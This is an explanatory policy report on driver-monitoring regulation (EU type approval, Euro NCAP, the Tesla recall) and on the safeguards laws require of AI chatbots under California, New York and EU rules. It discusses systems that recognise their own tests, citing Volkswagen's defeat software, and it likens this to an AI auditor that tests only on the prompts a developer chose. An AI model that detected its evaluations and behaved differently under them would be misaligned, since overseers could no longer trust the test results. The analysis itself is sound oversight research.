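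That part was meant to keep drivers from accidentally cancelling Autosteer. Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With that option on, steering by accident would also turn off the cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably. But NHTSA noted in a letter to Tesla that the option was not on by default in cars customers already owned. The drivers who most needed it were probably among the least likely to look for it in a menu.

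NHTSA also ran its own tests with the camera obscured and found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the remedy failed. NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, which gaps in Tesla's data make difficult. The test result is better evidence because it shows that, in at least one condition, the update did not make the warnings start any sooner.

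Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit would probably reach so many owners, but the figure only counts installations and can't show whether drivers pay more attention.

A California judge ruled in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot in the United States the following month, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Existing owners keep the software, and new Teslas in Europe still come with it, as Auto Connected Car's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026) explains.

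The published evidence on Autopilot does not settle whether the 2023 remedy worked. American regulators have meanwhile turned to Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires a driver to supervise it. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NHTSA moved its investigation of Full Self-Driving to the stage that usually precedes a recall and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

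The case also bears on European law, which lets the distraction warning suspend itself only if the assisted-driving function has an "appropriate" driver monitor. The technical requirements do not define "appropriate". If a steering-wheel check were enough, the driver could lose the better monitor just when the car gave them the least to do.

### Learning to satisfy the monitor

A camera is harder to satisfy than a steering-wheel sensor, but an inattentive driver can satisfy either. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has studied how people use driver assistance, told Fortune (2024) that a driver whose eyes are on the road can still be mentally "a million miles away". Her research suggests that people tend to lose focus once a system takes over the steering, because little is left for the brain to do.

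Drivers can also learn the system's timing without meaning to cheat. For example, a driver on a 60 km/h road might look down at a phone ten times an hour, for four seconds each time, in a car that beeps after 3.5 seconds. After a few weeks, the driver might have learned to look up after three seconds but now need 13 looks to read the same messages.

| | At first | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Looks per hour | 10 | 13 |
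| Length of each look | 4 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Total time looking down | 40 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Distance travelled during each look | 67 m | 50 m |
| Alerts | 10 | 0 |

The alerts have stopped, yet the driver spends almost as long looking down. This is still some improvement, because each look is shorter and the driver checks the road more often. But a manufacturer that counted only alerts would conclude that the problem had disappeared. To tell improvement from evasion, researchers need a record of where drivers look that doesn't depend on the warning system and includes looks too short to trigger it.

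Some adaptation is what the law is meant to encourage. Among Subaru owners who used the system at least occasionally, 43% agreed that they looked away from the road less with it on, and 63% said it helped them avoid distractions. The system also stays quiet during signalled lane changes, so drivers who want fewer beeps only have to signal, which is also good driving.

How drivers respond to an alert depends on what the sensor measures. If the easiest way to stop the alert is to look at the road, both lazy and careful drivers will do it. If it is to touch the steering wheel, drivers will learn to do that instead. The 3.5-second limit falls between these cases because it encourages drivers to take shorter looks away from the road, but not fewer.

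Drivers also adapt to a system's mistakes. Michael Passingham, a car expert at Which?, drove 11 different cars in three months and soon learned where each one's systems were likely to err. He thought that even the errors made him drive more consciously. The drivers in Kaß's simulator instead adapted by reacting less to the alarms. Their response is likely to be more common, because a professional tester has more reason than an ordinary driver to study a car's faults.

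### What this leaves of the benefit

Each of these responses removes part of the protection, and the losses multiply. The share of dangerous episodes in which a warning gets a driver to react is roughly:

benefit = share of cars with the system × share left on × share of episodes detected × share of drivers who respond

ADAC used a similar formula in its 2022 forecast. It began with 8,799 severe crashes that the club's rescue helicopters had attended on German motorways and rural roads between 2009 and 2019. A distracted, tired or medically incapacitated driver had caused 10.6% of them. ADAC then multiplied this figure by the share of cars that would have a monitor after 25 years (76% to 90%), the system's effectiveness (50% to 75%) and the share of time drivers would leave it on (95%).

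ADAC estimated that monitoring could prevent up to 7% of these crashes. The estimate rose to 16% when ADAC included other crashes in which distraction or tiredness may have played a part, such as rear-end collisions. Both figures use the most favourable inputs, and the least favourable ones give about 4% and 9%.

Even those inputs are generous. ADAC assumed a system that works in all weather and for every driver, and that detects heart attacks and strokes, which the EU mandate does not require. It could not measure effectiveness, so it took an insurers' estimate of 40% for emergency braking and raised it to 50%, reasoning that the inside of a car is easier to monitor than the road ahead. But emergency braking stops the car by itself, while a driver monitor that detects every lapse still prevents nothing if the driver ignores it. ADAC acknowledged that its method ignored how the system alerts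 the driver.

Adding that missing factor changes the result considerably. The response rates in the table below are invented, but the other figures come from the surveys, the forecast and the law.

| Factor | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with the system | 76% | 90% | ADAC's forecast after 25 years |
| Left on | 68% | 95% | Which? survey; ADAC's assumption |
| Episodes detected | 40% | 75% | EU drowsiness pass mark; ADAC's assumption |
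| Drivers who respond | 40% | 80% | Invented |
| **Benefit** | **8%** | **51%** | All four multiplied |

According to ADAC, distraction caused just over 5% of the severe crashes and tiredness just under 2%. If the benefit applies to this combined 7%, the warnings would prevent between 0.6% and 3.6% of all severe crashes outside towns. This estimate assumes that every driver who responds avoids the crash, which is too optimistic when the car has already travelled 58 metres between the driver looking down and the alert.

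By the same calculation, abolishing the off switch would raise the share of systems left on from 95% to 100% and increase the benefit by only about a twentieth, while doubling the share of drivers who respond to warnings would double it. A stricter rule could therefore easily do more harm than good if it made drivers resent the warnings and ignore more of them.

But the formula treats the factors as independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose ten drivers out of 100 are responsible for half of all long looks at the lap. They also get half of the alerts, so they have the strongest reason to turn the system off. If all ten do, the system is still on in 90% of cars but covers only 50% of the dangerous episodes. Teoh and Cicchino suspect a similar pattern, because the most common complaint among owners who had turned the monitoring off was that it gave too many alerts. A switch-off rate of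 4% may therefore reduce coverage of dangerous episodes by more than 4%.

The share of cars with a system can also mislead. ADAC cites a German trade survey in which the share of cars on the road with a drowsiness warning rose from 6% to 16% in three years, well before the mandate. But the simplest of these warnings were timers that told the driver to take a break after a set period, without detecting anything about the driver.

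### What crash data can and cannot show

Researchers have measured the effect of some driver-assistance systems on real crashes. Cox and colleagues cite studies in which forward-collision warning combined with emergency braking cut the risk of hitting the vehicle in front by up to half. Lane-departure warnings reduced the crashes they target by only 3% to 11%, and systems that steer the car back into its lane did slightly better.

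Neither of these systems monitors the driver, and they address different kinds of crash. But the lane warning is the better guide to what driver monitors can achieve, because it also relies on the driver to react. A reduction of 3% to 11% in the relevant crashes would be near the bottom of the table's range.

The evidence for speed warnings is a forecast, cited by Cox and colleagues, that widespread adoption of audible warnings would reduce fatal crashes by about 5%. If only 14% of drivers kept the sound on, as in the cars the observers checked, and those drivers were typical, the reduction would be about 0.7%. It would probably be even smaller, because drivers who choose to hear a speed warning are likely to need it least.

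The direct evidence on driver monitoring comes mostly from drivers' own accounts. In the Subaru survey, 19% of users believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash, while 63% had received alerts but never when they were at risk of crashing. These answers show that many owners value the system, but they are poor evidence that it prevented crashes, because a driver who looks up at a beep and sees brake lights cannot know whether they would have looked up anyway.

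Truck fleets could provide better evidence, because their vehicles cover long distances and their operators record crashes. The German survey asked drivers about their habits and opinions but did not compare crash rates. A convincing study would follow similar trucks with and without monitoring, and would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of a manager who reviews the alerts and speaks to the driver. No manager reviews alerts from the European distraction warning, because its data must stay in the vehicle.

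The European Commission's review of the GSR's safety systems, due by July 2027, will cover their use, performance and convenience. These match most of the factors in the benefit formula. But crash statistics are unlikely to show the distraction warning's effect by then, because it will have been compulsory in all new cars for only a year and so still be in a small share of the cars on the road.

The rules also make it hard to measure how often drivers leave the warning on. European observers could not repeat the American dealership study, because the warning would switch back on as soon as a mechanic started the car. The privacy rules would probably prevent the Commission from collecting records of alerts and responses from ordinary drivers. The Commission could instead recruit volunteers and put a separate research camera in their cars. This would also measure how often drivers respond to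 a warning, a factor ADAC had to leave out.

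## Who certifies the system and who checks it after sale

In the EU, a national authority verifies that a car's driver-monitoring warnings work before the car goes on sale, relying mainly on the manufacturer's own evidence and a short test by a technical service. For distraction, the test checks whether the system misses long looks away from the road, but not whether it wrongly warns attentive drivers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator usually steps in only after the cars are on the road.

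### From the manufacturer's trial to the certificate

A carmaker that wants to sell a new model across the EU applies to one country's approval authority, whose certificate is valid in every member state. The carmaker tests each driver monitor on people and then gives the authority and the technical service a documentation package, its written case that the system works.

For the distraction warning, the package explains when the system switches on and off, what it measures and which parts of this cabin count as looking away. It also lists the system's limitations, with evidence of how they affect performance. The carmaker must describe its repeated tests with human drivers, explain how it chose them and show that the system works for a representative part of the EU's driving population. It can use results from a simulator or another model if it explains how they apply to the hatchback.

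The technical service receives the package before it runs its own test. If the system passes and the rest of the car complies, the authority approves the type. The carmaker can then build any number of hatchbacks that match the approved type.

The European Commission protects some of the carmaker's documentation package as a trade secret. The carmaker discloses the system's list of signals solely so that the authority or the technical service can verify the system for approval. The technical service may not pass the list of secondary signals on to the authority, so the authority approves the car without seeing that list.

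The European Commission's *ADDW Q&A* (2025) answers questions about the rules from industry and others. The Commission published it in February 2025, seven months after the rules began to apply to new models.

### The distraction spot check

The technical service needs at least one test driver. By default, this person wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair apart from eyebrows, although the manufacturer may agree to relax these conditions. The driver's eyes must normally be no more than 10 cm in front of or behind, and 5 cm above or below, the eye point from which the regulation measures angles.

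The driver looks at up to 14 places, depending on what the car has: both knees, the lap, the passenger's footwell and seat, the glovebox, the air vents on each side of the driver, the instrument panel, the steering-wheel buttons, the gear lever, the heating controls, the infotainment screen and the rest of the centre console. The manufacturer proposes the exact points. The driver looks at each one at least once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, on a test track or in a simulated setting.

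Each look follows the same procedure:

1. The driver watches the road until the system has classed them as attentive for at least 15 seconds, or 60 seconds at the start of the test.
2. The driver looks at the point until the alert comes or is at least three seconds overdue.
3. The technical service records a miss if no alert comes within 4 seconds in the faster band or 6.5 seconds in the slower one. Both figures are the legal limit plus half a second for measurement error.
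4. After a miss, the service tests the point again, up to twice, with the driver doing something different each time.
5. The point fails only if the system misses both re-tests as well. A single failed point fails the whole system.

A miss counts only if the point lies inside the area where the law requires a warning. The service can also disregard a miss if the driver did something the manufacturer had listed in advance as not counting as distraction, and that action caused another of the car's systems to sound an alert in time.

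The re-tests make a system much more likely to pass. Suppose all 14 points lie inside the area, so 28 looks count, and the system misses a fixed share *m* of looks at random. The chance of passing is then (1 − *m*³)²⁸ with the re-tests and (1 − *m*)²⁸ without them.

| Share of looks missed | Chance of passing without re-tests | Chance of passing with re-tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
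| 20% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 30% | Under 0.1% | 46% |

Without re-tests, a system that caught 95% of looks would fail about three times out of four, which is too strict for a technology that has to interpret human behaviour. But re-tests also mean that a system that misses one look in five will probably pass. Real misses usually follow a pattern, however. A camera with a poor view of a driver looking at the glovebox will tend to miss that look every time, and the system will fail. The spot check is therefore better at finding blind spots than at finding a system that is unreliable everywhere.

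The test does not count false alarms. The Commission requires manufacturers to design the system to minimise false positives in real driving, but it sets no numerical limit. The spot check limits them only unintentionally, because a system that beeped constantly would never class the driver as attentive for long enough for the check to begin. A system that beeped at an attentive driver every two minutes could still pass.

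### A drowsiness test written by the manufacturer

Certification of a drowsiness system depends mainly on the manufacturer's trial on people, which a system can pass with an average sensitivity just above 40%. The technical service reviews the report and looks for anomalies in each participant's data, such as too many outliers. It may also ask for the full raw data from test drives it chooses, including data the manufacturer excluded. If sleep experts rated videos of the participants, the service can have some of the videos rated again.

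The service then runs a test in the car, following a script from the manufacturer. The European Commission requires at least one such script, which must trigger a warning. For example, the driver might hold the wheel still for several seconds at 100 km/h, then correct the steering sharply, and repeat this until the warning comes.

The technical service first judges whether the manufacturer's script can represent drowsy driving. The system then passes if it gives at least one warning. If it gives none, the service may repeat the test up to twice, and it must analyse the cause of every failed run. If the set-up did not cause the failure, the service may vary the test, but only within the ranges in the script.

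This test can show that the system works in this car and reacts to the pattern its designers had in mind. That is useful because the manufacturer may have run its trial on a different model or an earlier version of the software. But only the trial can show that the system recognises sleepy people, and a manufacturer is unlikely to fail a trial it designed itself.

### What the manufacturer's role gains and risks

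This design makes approval cheap. The distraction spot check needs one driver, one car and a few cameras, and the driving could take little more than ten minutes if nothing goes wrong. A trial with dozens of sleepy people would take weeks. If every technical service had to run its own, approval would cost far more and might not be more accurate.

The tests are also fairly repeatable, so two technical services that use the same points and speeds should usually reach the same result. This matters because one country's certificate allows sale across the EU. It is also practical to involve the manufacturer, because every cabin is different and the manufacturer's engineers know where the controls are. Manufacturers will probably disclose more about how a system works if competitors cannot read the details.

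The drawback is that the manufacturer knows the places, speeds and time limits in advance, so it can tune the system to pass without making it equally good at everything else. The test driver is also close to the easiest case for a camera. Some Subaru owners turned monitoring off because it had trouble with glasses, yet a European car can pass the spot check without being tested on anyone who wears them. The technical service does not have to run its own tests to check the manufacturer's evidence about other drivers.

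The testers also have limited independence. Manufacturers generally pay for the technical service's work and can choose which country to apply in, so a strict service risks losing customers. An AI auditor that tested a model only on prompts its developer had suggested would have similarly limited independence.

Some of this would be easy to fix. The technical service could choose the exact points itself, or bring a second driver with glasses and a beard. The test should catch a system that works only at the proposed points, even though manufacturers might object that a random test makes approval less certain.

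### What Volkswagen's software showed

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test. In a laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers. The software detected this from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

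A driver monitor could recognise its test at least as easily, because few real drivers have a bare face, watch the road for 15 seconds, stare at one knee for four seconds and then do the same with the other knee. A manufacturer would have a motive to cheat because customers dislike beeping. Its cars could respond after 3.5 seconds in the test and after six on the road. There is no public evidence that any manufacturer has done this, and the allowance for difficult conditions already lets manufacturers lawfully delay some warnings.

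The EU responded to the scandal by requiring emissions tests on real roads from 2017, which it had already been preparing, so that a car could no longer pass on laboratory results alone. It also replaced its approval law with *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which has applied since September 2020 and covers market surveillance, meaning checks on products already on sale. Each member state must now test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the year before, and never fewer than five. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

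### Surveillance, inspection and updates

A country that registers two million vehicles a year must run at least 50 surveillance tests. These have to cover everything from brakes to exhaust fumes, so few are likely to involve driver monitors. But the distraction check is cheap to repeat on a car from a dealer, and repeating it would expose a manufacturer that sold a worse system than the one it submitted for approval.

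For drowsiness monitoring, the technical service records the code of the manufacturer's test protocol on the approval certificate, so that surveillance authorities can request the protocol. But repeating the test would show only that the car still passes a test its manufacturer wrote. To catch software that detects when it is being tested, an authority would need to vary the procedure, for example by putting real night-shift workers in a simulator.

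If a car does not comply or poses a serious risk, the manufacturer must correct it, and the authorities can order a recall. These powers work best when the manufacturer has missed a clear numerical limit, such as 3.5 seconds. If the system failed only for drivers with glasses, the authority would have to show that the manufacturer's evidence about a representative population was wrong. An over-sensitive system would be even harder to recall, because neither driver-monitoring rule limits the number of false alarms.

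EU law requires a car's first roadworthiness inspection within four years of registration and another at least every two years after that. The inspector must be able to tell from the failure light whether each driver monitor is working. If the car and the available data allow it, the inspector must also be able to plug in a device to check that the system works and that nobody has altered its software. The manufacturer must protect the failure light against simple tampering or provide another way to check the system.

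An inspection can therefore find a dead camera, but the inspector does not test whether looking down for 3.5 seconds triggers a beep. Inspectors also may not know about recalls. An amendment from the Council of the European Union (2025) would allow, but not require, member states to check whether a car has an open recall for a defect that affects its safe operation.

Software updates create a further problem because they can change a car after the authority has approved it. UN Regulation 156, which applies to new cars in the EU, requires manufacturers to have a certified process for managing updates. They must track the software versions relevant to approval and assess before each update whether it affects an approved system. If it does, the authority must extend the approval before the manufacturer releases the update. For example, a change to how the camera estimates gaze could require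 an extension.

The manufacturer first decides whether an update matters, and it has an interest in deciding that it doesn't. Banning updates would still be worse, since they are the quickest way to fix a system that beeps too often. Re-testing is the larger weakness. An update might improve gaze tracking for most people but worsen it for drivers with narrow eyes or thick glasses, and a spot check with one driver without glasses would not reveal the difference.

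### Euro NCAP's demands above the legal minimum

Euro NCAP cannot keep a car off the market, but carmakers advertise its star ratings, which gives them a reason to do more than the law requires. In 2026 it raised the number of points a car can earn for driver monitoring. According to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, drowsiness and distraction alerts used to be worth two points, and more advanced monitoring is now worth up to 25.

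Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) sets out what a system must do to earn points, and Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) explains how laboratories check the system.

| | EU legal minimum | Euro NCAP from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h, 6 seconds from 20 km/h | 3 to 4 seconds from 20 km/h |
| Repeated short looks | Not covered | 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
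| Turning to the back seat | Not covered | Covered |
| Drowsiness | Level 8 on the Karolinska scale, from 70 km/h | Above level 7, from 50 km/h |
| Test driver's face | Bare by default | With a cap, hat, dark sunglasses or face mask, chosen at random |
| Choice of test points | Manufacturer proposes them | Euro NCAP picks at least half of the claimed locations at random |
| Unresponsive driver | No action by the car required | Car slows down and stops, or nearly stops |

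Euro NCAP's drowsiness threshold is in practice the same as the legal one, so the difference is the speed at which the system must work. A system that meets Euro NCAP's requirement should work for a nurse driving home across a city at 50 km/h, which the law does not require.

Euro NCAP also has a more useful rule for covered faces than the law does. The system must keep working when the driver wears a mask, and if dark sunglasses or a cap stop it from working, it must alert the driver within ten seconds. The law lets the manufacturer explain such temporary failures in the manual instead. Euro NCAP also requires the manufacturer to show that the system works for men and women from age 16–18 up to 80, for all skin tones, and for beards more than 15 cm long.

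A car that only warns the driver can earn at most 7.5 of the 25 points, because the rest depend on the car taking action. When the driver is distracted, for example, the car can earn points by triggering its collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier than usual, which helps even a driver who ignores every warning.

The system takes its strongest action when a driver does not respond. It may class a driver as unresponsive if they do not look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning or their eyes have been closed for at least six seconds. The car then gives a distinct warning and, within five seconds, starts to slow down while keeping to a lane, until it stops or is moving at less than 10 km/h. This could save someone who has had a stroke, but a false alarm could stop a healthy driver in traffic.

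Unlike the EU, Euro NCAP asks how often such errors occur. Its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) tells manufacturers to report false alerts per hour of ordinary driving alongside detection rates. It suggests values for both but does not use them as pass marks. The last column of the table shows how many hours without a false alert would be needed to be 95% confident that the false-alert rate is no higher than the suggested value.

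| Driver's state | Suggested rate of false alerts | Suggested detection rate | Hours needed to confirm the false-alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | One in 2 hours | 40% | 6 |
| Long distraction | One in 20 hours | 60% to 80% | 60 |
| Microsleep | One in 100 hours | 40% | 300 |
| Sleep | One in 200 hours | 40% | 600 |
| Unresponsive | One in 1,000 hours | 60% | 3,000 |

The suggested false-alert rate is rightly lowest where the car would take over and stop. But the guidance suggests recording only 60 to 200 hours of driving in total, which is enough to check the rate for long distraction but far too little to check it for sleep or an unresponsive driver.

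Euro NCAP adds a check that needs less data. A test driver takes each car on public roads and notes every irrelevant alert, such as a distraction warning when the driver is watching the road. If drivers are likely to find a feature seriously unacceptable, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points for that feature. This check depends on the judgement of a few people, but it gives manufacturers a direct reason to reduce false alarms, which the legal test does not.

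The same protocol gives up to five points for the design of the car's controls. A car needs physical controls for the horn, indicators and hazard lights to earn all five. This partly addresses the complaint about distracting touchscreens.

Consumer ratings still have limits. Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's dossier to assess drowsiness detection, although it reserves the right to investigate. Buyers who care mostly about price may ignore the ratings, and a manufacturer that accepts a poor score needs to meet only the legal minimum.

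### American self-certification and the braking delay

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets every federal safety standard, and no authority approves the car before it goes on sale. NHTSA buys some cars to test, investigates defects and can order a recall. This is why American standards need objective tests.

Self-certification is quicker and avoids the conflict of interest that arises when manufacturers pay the testers who approve their systems. But nobody outside the company has to examine a system until people are already using it. Tesla's Autopilot recall, for instance, came more than two years after NHTSA opened its main investigation. That investigation did examine what drivers actually did, including foreseeable misuse. An EU technical service could have confirmed that a steering-wheel sensor worked as described without discovering that drivers were not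 watching the road.

Neither certification system solves the problem of a deadline that comes before the technology is ready. Almost all new light vehicles in America already come with automatic emergency braking, but a federal standard due in 2029 sets much stricter requirements. The brakes must work at speeds up to 90 mph and avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a range of tests.

NHTSA has proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate to September 2031 for major manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. It announced the proposal on 24 November 2026 in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that the systems struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".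 The proposal is not final, and NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and the dangers of stopping unexpectedly.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.3.2026* (2026) also gives makers of small-series and special-purpose vehicles, such as ambulances and motorhomes, more time to fit distraction warnings in all new vehicles, with a deadline of July 2028. The deadlines for mass-market cars did not change, largely because the Commission had required only what existing systems could do.

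NHTSA took the opposite approach with braking, setting a standard ahead of the technology. This gives engineers a demanding target years in advance, but it also gives the industry a reason to ask for more time as the date approaches, and each extension makes the next deadline less believable. The European approach delivers a modest safeguard on time, but it depends on the Commission raising the minimum later. The next stage of the distraction rules, due by July 2027, will be the first test of whether it does.

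## What the law already requires AI products to build in

Lawmakers have begun to require built-in safeguards in AI products too, but few of these requirements include a number that a tester could check, like the 3.5 seconds in the distraction rules. California and New York require companion chatbots to show reminders on a schedule and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has required companies to stop their image generators from producing sexual deepfakes. Its requirements for human oversight and accuracy will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

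An inspector used to car rules would ask what triggers each duty, what the product must then do, what numerical standard it must meet, whether the user can switch it off, and who checks compliance.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, game characters that only talk about the game, and ordinary smart speakers. The operator of a general-purpose assistant has to judge whether people could use it for companionship, whereas a carmaker can look up its vehicle's category.

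New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's in January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. In the table, "no provision" means that the law neither provides for an off switch for that duty nor bans one.

| Duty | Trigger | Required action | Number to test | Can the user turn it off? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
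| California: AI notice | A reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | State clearly that it is artificial | None | No provision | Injured users, in court |
| California: break reminder | A long conversation with a user the operator knows is a minor | Suggest a break and state that the chatbot is not human | At least every 3 hours | Possibly, as it must be on "by default" | Injured users, in court |
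| California: sexual content | The operator knows the user is a minor | Take "reasonable measures" against explicit images and advice to engage in sexual conduct | None | No provision | Injured users, in court |
| California: suicide protocol | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service, under a published protocol | None | No provision | Injured users, in court |
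| New York: AI notice | Any conversation with an AI companion | State that the user is not communicating with a human | At the start, up to once a day, then at least every 3 hours | No provision | Attorney general |
| New York: suicide protocol | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Make reasonable efforts to detect this and refer the user to a crisis service | None | No provision | Attorney general |

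The three-hour reminders are the easiest of these to test. A tester opens an account, keeps talking for three hours and checks whether the reminder appears. In California, the tester would also have to give an age under 18. Like the timers in the simplest drowsiness warnings, the reminders don't detect anything about the user. They therefore can't misclassify a user, but they also don't help one who is in crisis after 20 minutes.

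Even this duty is less precise than the car distraction rules, which at least set a minimum for the interruptions that a system must ignore. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) and the Californian statute both apply the three-hour interval to "continuing" interactions, but neither specifies how long a pause must last to end one. A teenager could talk to a chatbot for two hours and 50 minutes, stop for dinner and then talk for just as long again. If the operator restarts the clock after dinner, the teenager gets no break reminder in California. In New York, they might see only the notice at the start.

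California's reminder must be on "by default", which suggests that someone can turn it off. The statute doesn't specify whether a child can do this or only a parent, or whether the reminder must turn back on in the next conversation. The car rules, by contrast, require the warnings to turn back on each time the car starts.

### What a suicide protocol has to achieve

The suicide protocols are much harder to test because they depend on detecting a state of mind. New York requires only reasonable efforts, according to the law firm Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. California forbids operators to run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line.

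A tester could type an unmistakable statement and see whether the referral appears. If it didn't, that would be good evidence against the operator, but the operator could reply that it maintains a protocol and that no protocol catches everything. Neither state specifies what share of cases the chatbot must detect. California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't name one. The drowsiness rules have faults, but they name a scale and the level at which the car must warn.

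From July 2027, Californian operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must publish data from the reports. The count will show whether a safeguard is active, but not whether it works. The table compares two invented chatbots, each with 1,000 users in crisis.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis who get a referral | 900 | 300 |
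| Users in crisis who get none | 100 | 700 |
| Other users who get a referral | 100 | 700 |
| **Referrals reported to the state** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

Chatbot A has a sensitivity of 90% and chatbot B has a sensitivity of 30%, yet their reports would be identical. An operator could also raise its count by showing the hotline to everyone. This would do less harm than a false refusal, since the user can keep talking, but users who see the hotline every day will probably stop noticing it.

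The states also enforce their laws differently. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A tester who merely finds that a reminder is missing has not been injured and so cannot sue under this provision. New York does not allow private suits, but its attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, which goes to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Both states enforce their laws after a product is released, as the US does with cars, but neither law includes an official test procedure.

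The federal government may also challenge such laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws in court. Nelson Mullins, another law firm, points out that the order does not override state law as an act of Congress could.

### Finding out who is a minor

California's duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor. The statute does not require operators to ask for, estimate or verify a user's age (known as age assurance). An operator that never asks will know of fewer minors and have to send fewer reminders, so operators have an incentive not to ask. The statute also does not specify whether an operator "knows" the age of a user who mentions in conversation that they are in eighth grade. Operators must tell all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. This warning does not require operators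 to detect minors, but it leaves children to decide whether to use the chatbot.

New York avoids the problem by requiring the same notice for users of every age. This is sensible for a mild measure, because an unneeded reminder takes only a few seconds of an adult's time. The same approach would be a poor way to regulate sexual content, because treating everyone as a child would block lawful uses for most adults.

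As signed in October 2025, California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems from January 2027 to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device. The device then passes an age bracket to apps. A developer that receives the bracket counts as knowing the user's age range, so a chatbot operator that received it could no longer claim not to know. This closes part of the gap in the chatbot law. But the device accepts whatever age is entered during setup, so a child can pass for an adult by entering a false birth date.

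Stricter age checks burden adults more. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are under 18, and software that estimates age from their writing flags 90% of the minors and 10% of the adults. It flags 90 minors and 90 adults, and misses ten minors. If users can lift the restrictions only by showing an identity document, 90 adults have to identify themselves because of the software's mistake.

### The EU's AI Act and its new dates

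The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers many more products than the state laws. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates and added a ban.

| Duty and start date | Trigger | Required action | Number to test | Can the user turn it off? | Who checks |
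|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice (Article 50), 2 August 2026 | A person interacts directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious | Inform the person that it is AI | None | No provision | Authorities, after release |
| Marking (Article 50), 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | The system generates audio, images, video or text | Add a mark that software can detect | None | No provision | Authorities, after release |
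| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material (Article 5), 2 December 2026 | The system can foreseeably produce such material | Prevent it with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards | None | No provision | Authorities, after release |
| Human oversight (Article 14), 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A high-risk system is in use | Let a person understand, override and stop it | Two people must confirm some biometric matches | The overseer can stop the AI itself | Usually the provider, before release |
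| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15), 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The system is high-risk | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare the accuracy | Whatever accuracy the provider declares | No provision | Usually the provider, before release |

The high-risk duties were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

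The driver-monitoring dates for mass-market cars held because the Commission required only what existing systems could do. The AI Act set its dates before anyone had worked out what "appropriate" accuracy meant in practice. Postponing them was probably better than enforcing a requirement nobody could interpret, but during the delay hiring systems can reject applicants without having to meet these standards.

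For most systems, the high-risk rules also lack a second date, like the one in the car rules, after which old designs must comply. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final date, 2 August 2030.

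Companies update AI products often, so many of them will lose this exemption. But the exemption gives companies a reason to describe an update as minor, or to delay an improvement that would bring the whole system under the law. The marking duty, by contrast, follows the approach used for cars. It applied to new systems in August 2026 and to older ones four months later.

### Oversight and accuracy without a pass mark

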